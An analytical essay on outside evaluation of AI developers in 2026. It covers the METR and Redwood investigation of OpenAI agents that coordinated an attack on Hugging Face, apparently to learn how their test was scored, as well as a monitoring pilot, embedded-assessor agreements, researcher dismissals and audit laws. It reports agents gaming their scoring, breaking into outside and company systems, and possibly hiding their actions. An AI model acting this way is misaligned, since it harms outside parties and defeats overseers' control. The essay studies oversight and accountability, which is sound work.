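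The outside investigators found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how their test was automatically scored. The outside report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own, published the same day, was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and their assignment did not include checking its claims.

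The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

METR had published a longer list of questions the day before, including whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The agreement with OpenAI left these questions out, along with the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face, although the agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR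 expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The narrow scope probably helped the investigators publish on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. METR had argued that a limited first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. But readers could not learn from the report whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

#### What the investigators could see

The investigators could not query the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Keeping the model switched off after it attacked a company is a reasonable precaution against accidents, and the objection is more convincing because OpenAI applied the same rule to its own staff.

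The restriction still weakened the investigation. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents only after it reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. METR and Redwood could not run such experiments on the main model, so they had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents had written.

They also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, using a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlap and total about 1,300 transcripts, so the investigators had just over a fifth of the material for four of their six days. On the third visit they learned that a word they had taken for a stage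 of the agents' project was an agent's name.

Nine OpenAI researchers also spoke to the investigators in some depth. The company gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free computing time and raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

They needed this capacity because three people could not read so many long transcripts in six days. They left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. They warned that it made mistakes and that they could not rule out that it had misled them. With more time, they could have checked more of its work by hand.

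#### What they could publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of these in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the authors paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The authors marked these gaps, and a statement on the first page says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

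OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the authors changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They admit they worried that their work "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. This concern affected their judgement in drafting and editing the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims. They praise OpenAI for involving them while its own investigation was under way and for being "very forthcoming" with answers and data.

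The praise is partly justified, because OpenAI tripled the length of the visit and supplied transcripts that its original agreement apparently did not require. But readers can learn from a statement about redactions only that OpenAI removed a passage, not whether an author chose a milder word before OpenAI asked for one.

An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The commenter argued that the law should require this access after serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

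### The monitoring pilot

In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, two researchers from METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's agent-monitoring system. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that "never left the premises", as Channel NewsAsia reports. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws they found that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

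The public summary of the evaluators' 61-page report appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which summarises a CNBC report, METR and Redwood said that the pilot was not meant to provide full public transparency about the system and that they expected more in future evaluations.

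Most of these terms clearly relate to an objection. Company devices make it harder to copy secret code, and an escort makes it harder to wander into unrelated projects. The risk of helping attackers justified keeping details of the flaws private, at least until OpenAI had fixed the flaws.

The ban on disclosing redactions is much harder to justify. An attacker or a competitor would learn almost nothing from a sentence such as "OpenAI removed some details from this section". OpenAI allowed such statements in the Hugging Face investigation, with the same two organisations and during some of the same weeks. It may have been willing to try deeper access only with more control over publication, which is a fair condition for a trial. A permanent ban would leave readers unable to judge how much of an evaluator's report they were seeing.

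### The September pledges and the October talks

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised much more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

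Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. At the end of September, leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with President Trump. It lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures without specifying how to carry it out.

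The developers' worries about secrecy soon complicated these promises. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The companies also worried that embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators as they worked, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

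Reuters does not name its sources for this account, and both companies disputed parts of it. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators who had worked with Anthropic before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models operate and the two sides built a working relationship.

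OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The Hugging Face report is consistent with this, but the monitoring pilot is not, because its evaluators had no right to disclose redactions. The pilot may have been an exception, since it took place before the September pledge, but the restricted summary came out after OpenAI made this statement.

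#### Redaction compared with approval

A redaction right lets the company remove particular facts from a report, and the evaluator can publish the rest. If the company has a right of approval instead, it could block the whole report by never agreeing to it. A confidentiality clause can have nearly the same effect. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract treated everything an evaluator learned on site as confidential, the evaluator could publish very little without permission.

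Even a narrow right leads to disputes when the same fact is both secret and relevant to safety. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can cause arguments and redactions. In the invented reward scheme discussed earlier, a company could remove the details of its grader as a trade secret, and the reader would lose the best explanation of why the agent lies.

Anthropic has some reason to treat new evaluators differently, since it doesn't yet know how carefully they handle secrets. But new evaluators are probably the least able to resist an unwelcome edit, because they have no reputation and may need the company's approval to build one. A less restrictive contract could let the company check their reports for confidential facts without giving it a veto over their conclusions.

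Reuters does not say which rule would apply to Faculty, the Accenture-owned business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also has other dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic had said only that it was still deciding what evaluators could see and how they would report. Outside review of Anthropic's published safety arguments continued. METR reviewed two sections of the company's August Risk Report. Its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings appeared on 20 October, and its review of the section on automated research and development followed on 5 November.

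### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company accused the three of mishandling confidential information, including by passing some to an outside AI safety organisation. The reports did not identify the information or the organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

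On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said it had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three dismissed researchers had described in an open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement, in which OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

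The researchers describe the events differently. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

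OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. An employee passing trade secrets to an evaluator without permission would be the kind of leak that developers fear. If the researchers' account is correct, OpenAI punished people for helping with a review it had requested.

In either case, the dismissals are likely to make other employees more careful. An evaluator might ask an engineer about a weakness she knows of in a safeguard. If she does not know where the company draws the line between cooperation and a breach of trust, her safest response is to refer the evaluator to her manager. Wang warned that employees would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases, for example by giving staff written rules on what they may tell evaluators and promising not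 to punish anyone for following them.

### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Assessors would get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

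Apollo has the longest assignment of known length. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning.

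METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey. The two also have a preliminary agreement on another review of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI expects this review to be broader than the summer pilot, but they have not yet agreed on its scope.

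Transluce, a research organisation, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, examining how well the company's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's announcement in his newsletter, thezvi, notes that Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

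Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but it gives outsiders less evidence about OpenAI's claims than the other three agreements do.

#### Redactions and interviews

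Apollo's published terms limit OpenAI's control more clearly than the summer arrangements did. Apollo will write two reports, each setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

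OpenAI can also withhold information before Apollo sees it if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable. Withholding is a greater problem for an evaluator than redaction, because an evaluator can judge whether removing a passage it has read matters, but has to trust the company's reason for withholding evidence it has never seen. Apollo's right to report which questions it could not assess helps if it knows what is missing.

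Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. If any other employee approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

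Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system stopped working for two weeks in June. Apollo could check the system's logs for the gap and report it if it found one. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The rule protects the company from an employee's faulty memory and gives Apollo a way to turn an informal remark into evidence. But it works badly for facts that were never written down, such as whether a manager told staff to ignore a warning. In those cases, the most Apollo could publish might be that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

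#### Critics of the agreements

The three dismissed researchers consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the September commitment to employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise". Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

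Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. She also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

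OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI did not explain in its reply why assessors cannot read Slack.

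OpenAI may have defensible reasons for that restriction. Internal messages contain employees' private conversations and trade secrets from projects unrelated to the review. Showing them to outsiders can also create legal problems, for example by weakening the confidentiality of the company's legal advice. That risk was realistic, since California sued OpenAI around the time of the announcement over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control.

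But these reasons justify filtering the messages more than withholding all of them. OpenAI could let an assessor choose search terms, such as the name of a monitoring system and a range of dates, and have someone remove private and legally protected messages from the results. The assessor could then report how many messages the company had removed and on what grounds. This would take staff time, and the assessor could still miss a conversation that used different words.

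The agreements gave evaluators far more time than before. If six Apollo staff work full time for four months, or about 85 business days, they will put in about 510 days of work, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigators. Transluce has six weeks, or 30 business days, which is 50% longer than the European code's minimum of 20. OpenAI also provides material that customers never see, including source code and checkpoints.

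OpenAI therefore gave evaluators more employee-like access to technical material than to people. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments directly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator can test a model with checkpoints and training data, but would need records of the decision and conversations with the people involved to find out whether managers acted on a warning. Transluce's planned second stage would address part of this gap, but OpenAI had only said that it intended to carry it out.

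### The restrictions and possible alternatives

For many of these restrictions, the same developer or a competitor had already accepted less strict terms. In METR's early 2026 study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control (METR, 2026). METR also said that the companies had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

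These comparisons weaken the claim that stricter terms are necessary but do not refute it. A company may reasonably trust a familiar evaluator more than a new one, and an evaluator that reads source code can reveal more than one that only queries a model. In such cases, the developer should be able to name the extra risk. The table lists the main restrictions, including two that were still under discussion or applied only to new evaluators.

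| Restriction | Objection it serves | Less restrictive alternative | Use of the alternative elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queries to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack | Accidents | Supervised queries on an isolated machine | Partly: Anthropic's own researchers reran Mythos 5 in simulations after its incidents |
| Company devices that stay on the premises | Theft and trade secrets | Remote tests in a secure enclave | Yes, for a Gemini model; no known case for internal code and documents |
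| Redaction of any non-public information | Trade secrets | Redaction of confidential information only, and never just because it is unfavourable | Yes: OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo |
| No right to disclose redactions | Possibly hazardous information, but the link is weak | A public statement on whether important information is missing | Yes: the Hugging Face investigation and METR's study of four developers |
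| Approval of new evaluators' reports | Trade secrets | Approval of non-public evidence only | Yes: METR's study of four developers, including Anthropic |
| Interviews only with approved employees | Trade secrets and staff time | General permission for employees to share confidential information with the evaluator | Yes: Anthropic agreed to this for METR's review of its cyber incidents |
| Company attestation for what employees say | Trade secrets, and the risk of publishing errors | A fixed period for the company to correct mistakes before publication | No known case in an embedded evaluation |
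| No access to internal messages | Trade secrets and exposure to lawsuits | Filtered searches on agreed topics | No known case in an embedded evaluation |
| Scope limited to one training run | Trade secrets and staff time | A broader survey of misaligned behaviour | Partly: METR's study of four developers covered agents across each company |
| No simultaneous work for two developers | Trade secrets | Limits on the individuals who saw the most sensitive material | No known case, but METR reviewed monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 without a ban |

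## Which objections fit the record of adoption since 2020

Developers accepted some kinds of outside checks years before others, and the order helps explain why verification spread slowly. A developer can sincerely give one reason for refusing a check when the real obstacle is something else. If fear of theft had been the main obstacle, for example, checks that don't require access to the model weights should have spread quickly after 2020.

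### What each explanation predicts

Five explanations lead to different expectations:

- If developers mainly fear theft or the loss of trade secrets, they should adopt mechanisms that need little access early and those that need deep access late.
- If cost is the main obstacle, the richest developers should lead.
- If competition is the obstacle, as in the two-developer game, developers should hold back individually and move together once a rule or a shared pledge covers them all.
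- If incentives are too weak, so that a developer gains little by accepting checks and loses little by refusing them, adoption should follow pressure from governments, customers and the press.
- If the tools are immature, hardware and cryptographic methods should lag behind methods that need only people and documents.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some of their predictions overlap. A short external test is cheap and reveals few secrets, so its early spread would fit both the cost and secrecy explanations. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the predictions differ, such as a cheap mechanism that reveals little but still spread slowly.

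### The ten mechanisms in late 2026

The table rates the ten mechanisms from the 2020 report by how far Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had adopted them. "Routine" means most of the five use a mechanism for their main models and outsiders get some evidence from it. "Partial" means at least two use it, but irregularly or with little evidence for outsiders. "Trial" means isolated tests. Question marks show doubtful ratings, and the other columns are rough judgements.

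| Mechanism | Adoption by late 2026 | Outside access needed | Cost | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | Partial: tests before release since at least 2023, embedded reviews in 2026 | Medium to high | High | Medium: lighter audits only |
| Red team exercises | Routine, mostly in-house | Low | Medium | High |
| Bias and safety bounties | Partial (?) | Low | Low | High |
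| Sharing of AI incidents | Partial: a burst of disclosures from July 2026 | Low | Low, apart from bad publicity | High |
| Audit trails | Partial (?): OpenAI gave investigators selected transcripts in August 2026 | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |
| Interpretability research | Trial (?): OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, November 2026 | High | Medium | Low to medium |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | No known use in checking a frontier model (?) | Low | High | Low for large models |
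| Secure hardware | Trial: a public model in 2024, a Gemini model in 2026 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Measurement of computing power | Partial (?): laws use thresholds, but outside checks are not known | Low | Low | Medium |
| Computing power for academics | Unclear (?): depends mainly on governments | None | High, for taxpayers | High |

Published documents such as system cards, which were not on the 2020 list, became routine as well.

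### Differences between mechanisms

Seven of the ten mechanisms need little or no outside access, but only red teaming clearly became routine, so fears of theft and lost secrets cannot explain the whole record. They better explain auditing, where developers started with the shallowest access, although cost would explain that too. The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, according to OpenAI's system card. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described the first of their four assurance levels as the peak of current practice.

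The three mechanisms that got no further than trials are interpretability, privacy-preserving machine learning and secure hardware. All three depend on technology that was not ready for large models in 2020, as the immature-tools explanation predicts. Brundage and colleagues reported that year that secure enclaves were available on general-purpose processors but not on the specialised AI chips that ran the biggest models. This was a larger problem than slower training. In one experiment they cited, training a small image-recognition model took only about 5 percent longer inside an enclave (12.9 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with 12.3 minutes outside).

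Nvidia had a suitable chip by 2023, but Google did not test a closed model on an evaluator's private prompts until 2026. Immature tools better explain the lack of adoption before 2023 than the delay afterwards. From 2023, a developer that wanted to use an enclave could have started on the legal agreements and code review, which turned out to be the main expenses, but nobody required any developer to do so.

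Evaluation methods are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. A developer could reasonably object to paying for an audit with such uncertain results, but the same weakness affects developers' own tests, which they still rely on when deciding to release a model.

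### Why companies were slow to share incidents

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers seldom shared reports of incidents. Concerns about theft, trade secrets, cost and immature tools don't explain this, because an incident report costs little to write, needs no new technology and need not reveal how a company built its model. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and other organisations, was building an incident database at the time, but volunteers and contractors had to collect the cases from public sources.

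The 2020 report describes sharing as "costly to do unilaterally", since the company that reports bears the embarrassment. In 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would share information to help manage AI risks, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. A shared pledge should have helped, but outsiders had no good way to tell what a company had left out, so a company that broke the promise was unlikely to suffer much for it.

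Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company 10 in lost reputation, while getting caught hiding it costs 30. If *p* is the chance that outsiders find out anyway, hiding the incident costs 30*p* on average. Disclosure is cheaper only if

30*p* > 10, or *p* > 1/3.

Hiding the incident costs the company 3 on average when the chance of discovery is 10 percent, so it keeps quiet, but at 50 percent the average cost rises to 15 and the company does better to disclose.

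The events of July 2026 probably raised *p*. After OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records, and reporters started asking other companies about similar cases. ITPro describes a "wave of admissions" that followed. Google confirmed its breaches publicly only after a newspaper asked about them. Disclosure may also have become less embarrassing, because a break-in looked less unusual once another company had admitted one.

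The 2020 report proposed another way to reduce the harm that disclosing an accident does to a company. A neutral organisation would collect private reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the companies' names. If this cut the harm from 10 to 2, a company would do better to report whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 1 in 15. But few companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had the accident.

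New reporting rules also address the problem, but they cover different incidents. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They have two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) allows 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

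The Illinois law would probably not have required reports of most of the 2026 break-ins. Its definition of a critical incident generally requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. From 2029, the state will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it reviews, which is close to what the 2020 report proposed. The individual reports will be exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

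Companies still have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. ITPro reports that California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. A lawsuit of this kind may make a company more careful with its models, but it may also make other companies more guarded in their incident reports.

### Differences between developers

Cost does not seem to explain which large developers accepted outside testing first. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Google and Meta earned far more at the time and could have afforded the same tests more easily. Cost may still explain why small developers do less. The European code allows smaller companies to ask the EU's AI Office for support or resources.

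Competition explains some of the timing. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their agreements with the US institute on the same day, and two years later OpenAI endorsed embedded evaluation soon after Anthropic proposed it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that in 2025 they also tested each other's public models and published the results. Both seem to have found it easier to accept scrutiny when their closest rival accepted it too. But they did not wait for a rule that covered Google, Meta or xAI, which suggests that these early checks put them at little competitive disadvantage.

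The exchange of tests also weakens the case against shallow access. Companies have most reason to keep secrets from direct competitors, yet each of the two let the other test its models with some external safeguards relaxed. The exchange provides little evidence about deeper access, since both models were already on sale and PYMNTS mentions no access to weights or internal documents.

xAI's choices fit the trade-secret explanation fairly well. It is suing California over a law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data. In Europe, it signed the code's safety chapter, which provides for outside evaluators, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company worried mainly about disclosing its data would make roughly this choice. Worries about copyright claims could have led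 to the same one, and signing the chapter does not prove that xAI gave any evaluator good access.

Shared pledges did not produce uniform practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all signed the White House accord in September 2026, but the best-documented embedded reviews that year took place at Anthropic and OpenAI. Two months may be too short for the others to follow. How companies present themselves could also matter, because a company that tells customers and recruits it is unusually careful has more to gain from an outsider who confirms it.

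### What changed after July 2026

Access became deeper within a few months of the Hugging Face attack. In January 2026, practice had not gone beyond the first assurance level. By November, OpenAI had agreed to give Apollo Research four months of access to OpenAI's source code, training data and some of its staff. That resembles the second assurance level in several respects, although Apollo is not auditing the whole company.

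Some developers had begun this process before the attack. METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, and Anthropic added outside review to its Risk Reports in February. The incidents then sped up the change, so the summer's bad publicity accounts for only part of it.

At least three things changed in 2026. Security methods improved, with the first enclave test of a closed model and an early white-box interface. Evaluators gained money and staff, as METR's fundraising and Accenture's entry show. Public pressure also rose sharply. Any of these could have led to deeper access, and they may have reinforced one another.

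Better security technology probably had the smallest effect. OpenAI protected its secrets with company devices, escorts and redactions, all of which it could have used in 2020. The shortage of evaluators did limit long reviews, and the November agreements would have been harder to staff a year earlier. But only three outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI agreed to let them in eight days after disclosing it. Neither the number of evaluators nor the available technology can have changed much in that time. CNBC wrote in October that evaluators had occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry two months earlier.

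OpenAI may also have wanted outside help regardless of its critics, if its managers realised that their own staff could miss an attack by hundreds of agents. Its actions fit both this explanation and pressure from critics. It tripled the length of the investigators' stay and gave them free computing time, as a company looking for answers might. But it left out the questions of whether its training had caused the agents' behaviour and whether its planned fixes would work, which such a company would presumably want an outsider to examine.

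Weak incentives are consistent with both the slow sharing of incidents and the speed of the response in 2026. Brundage and colleagues had named incentives as one of four urgent challenges that January, along with audit quality, the number of auditors and the readiness of deeper methods. They wanted governments to settle questions about insurance for AI risks and require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. Insurers that must pay for accidents have a reason to demand audits. However, Brundage and colleagues favour auditing, so they may be inclined to see secrecy as a problem that good access rules can solve.

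The incentive explanation is easy to fit to events in hindsight, because AI companies have faced pressure in almost every year since 2020. The next two years will provide a fairer test. If public attention fades and developers let the new arrangements lapse, weak incentives will look like the main obstacle. If developers extend them anyway, a shortage of evaluators and experience will seem a more likely cause of the earlier delay.

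### What the law requires

The laws and agreements adopted since 2025 try to meet the developers' objections in different ways:

| Measure | What it says about outside checks | Main limits | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter (July 2025) | Qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk | Two exceptions, described below; companies choose whether to sign | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed; Meta is not on the Commission's list |
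| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | An annual independent audit from 2028 | Covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Concern independent verifiers and a state registry of AI auditors | They address who may check developers more than what developers must reveal (?) | Anthropic and OpenAI supported both |
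| White House accord (September 2026) | Companies will work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Voluntary, with no rules on access | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed |

#### The exceptions in the European code

A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have outsiders test its model in addition to its own tests. The evaluators should get adequate information and computing power and, where appropriate, access to activations, gradients and a helpful-only version of the model. They must have security measures and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

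One exception covers a model at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the company must foresee no materially different danger. The company makes this comparison itself, which is a weakness. The exception would excuse a smaller version of an existing model but not normally a new flagship.

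The other exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible response to the shortage of evaluators, but the exception does not specify what pay or contract terms the company has to offer. A company could fail to find an evaluator partly because its own terms, such as severe limits on publication, led evaluators to turn down the work.

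The code also lets companies limit evaluators' access for security reasons. Companies must consider the risks to the model when they give evaluators deeper access, and their duty to evaluators does not override their duty to protect the weights against insiders. A company can therefore still object that access risks theft, but it has also promised to provide adequate access, and simply refusing would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

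#### The audit in Illinois

WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) calls Illinois's annual audit requirement a first in the nation, since New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify.

SB 315 accommodates the secrecy objection but still requires developers to give auditors access. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require reviews to take place on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. It can redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. OpenAI's ban on disclosing redactions in its monitoring pilot would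 be hard to reconcile with this rule.

The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, although the developer can pay for the audit if the fee does not depend on the result. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might conflict with this rule, depending on how the state interprets "financial interest".

The law has two important limits. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The state is entitled only to the redacted report, and the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything, so officials have little chance to judge whether the company was right to remove something.

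CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that lawmakers delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified how auditors must protect proprietary information, partly to address concerns Anthropic had raised. Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI also supported it, after opposing California's SB 1047 in 2024. Both bills required annual outside audits, so OpenAI's shift suggests that it does not object to audits as such. The shift is weak evidence about any single objection because the bills also differed in other ways.

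Supporting SB 315 required little sacrifice from developers in some respects. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, which is about 24 minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its reported $65 billion a year. The law also makes large rivals accept the same audits, so a company could support it both because it thought the rules were good and because they served its interests.

Trade groups were less supportive. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This objection to immature tools is fair, although a start date of 2028 leaves some time to write standards. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, the Chamber of Progress, which lists Google and Amazon as partners, also objected. Its partners may not all share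 its position.

### Signs of a self-serving objection

Outsiders can check whether a company's behavior fits its objection, even though they can't know its motives. If a company truly worries about leaks, it should accept a safer way of doing the same check and withhold the material from other outsiders who could leak it just as easily. It should also redact secrets from reports at the same rate whether or not they are embarrassing.

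#### Refusing safer alternatives

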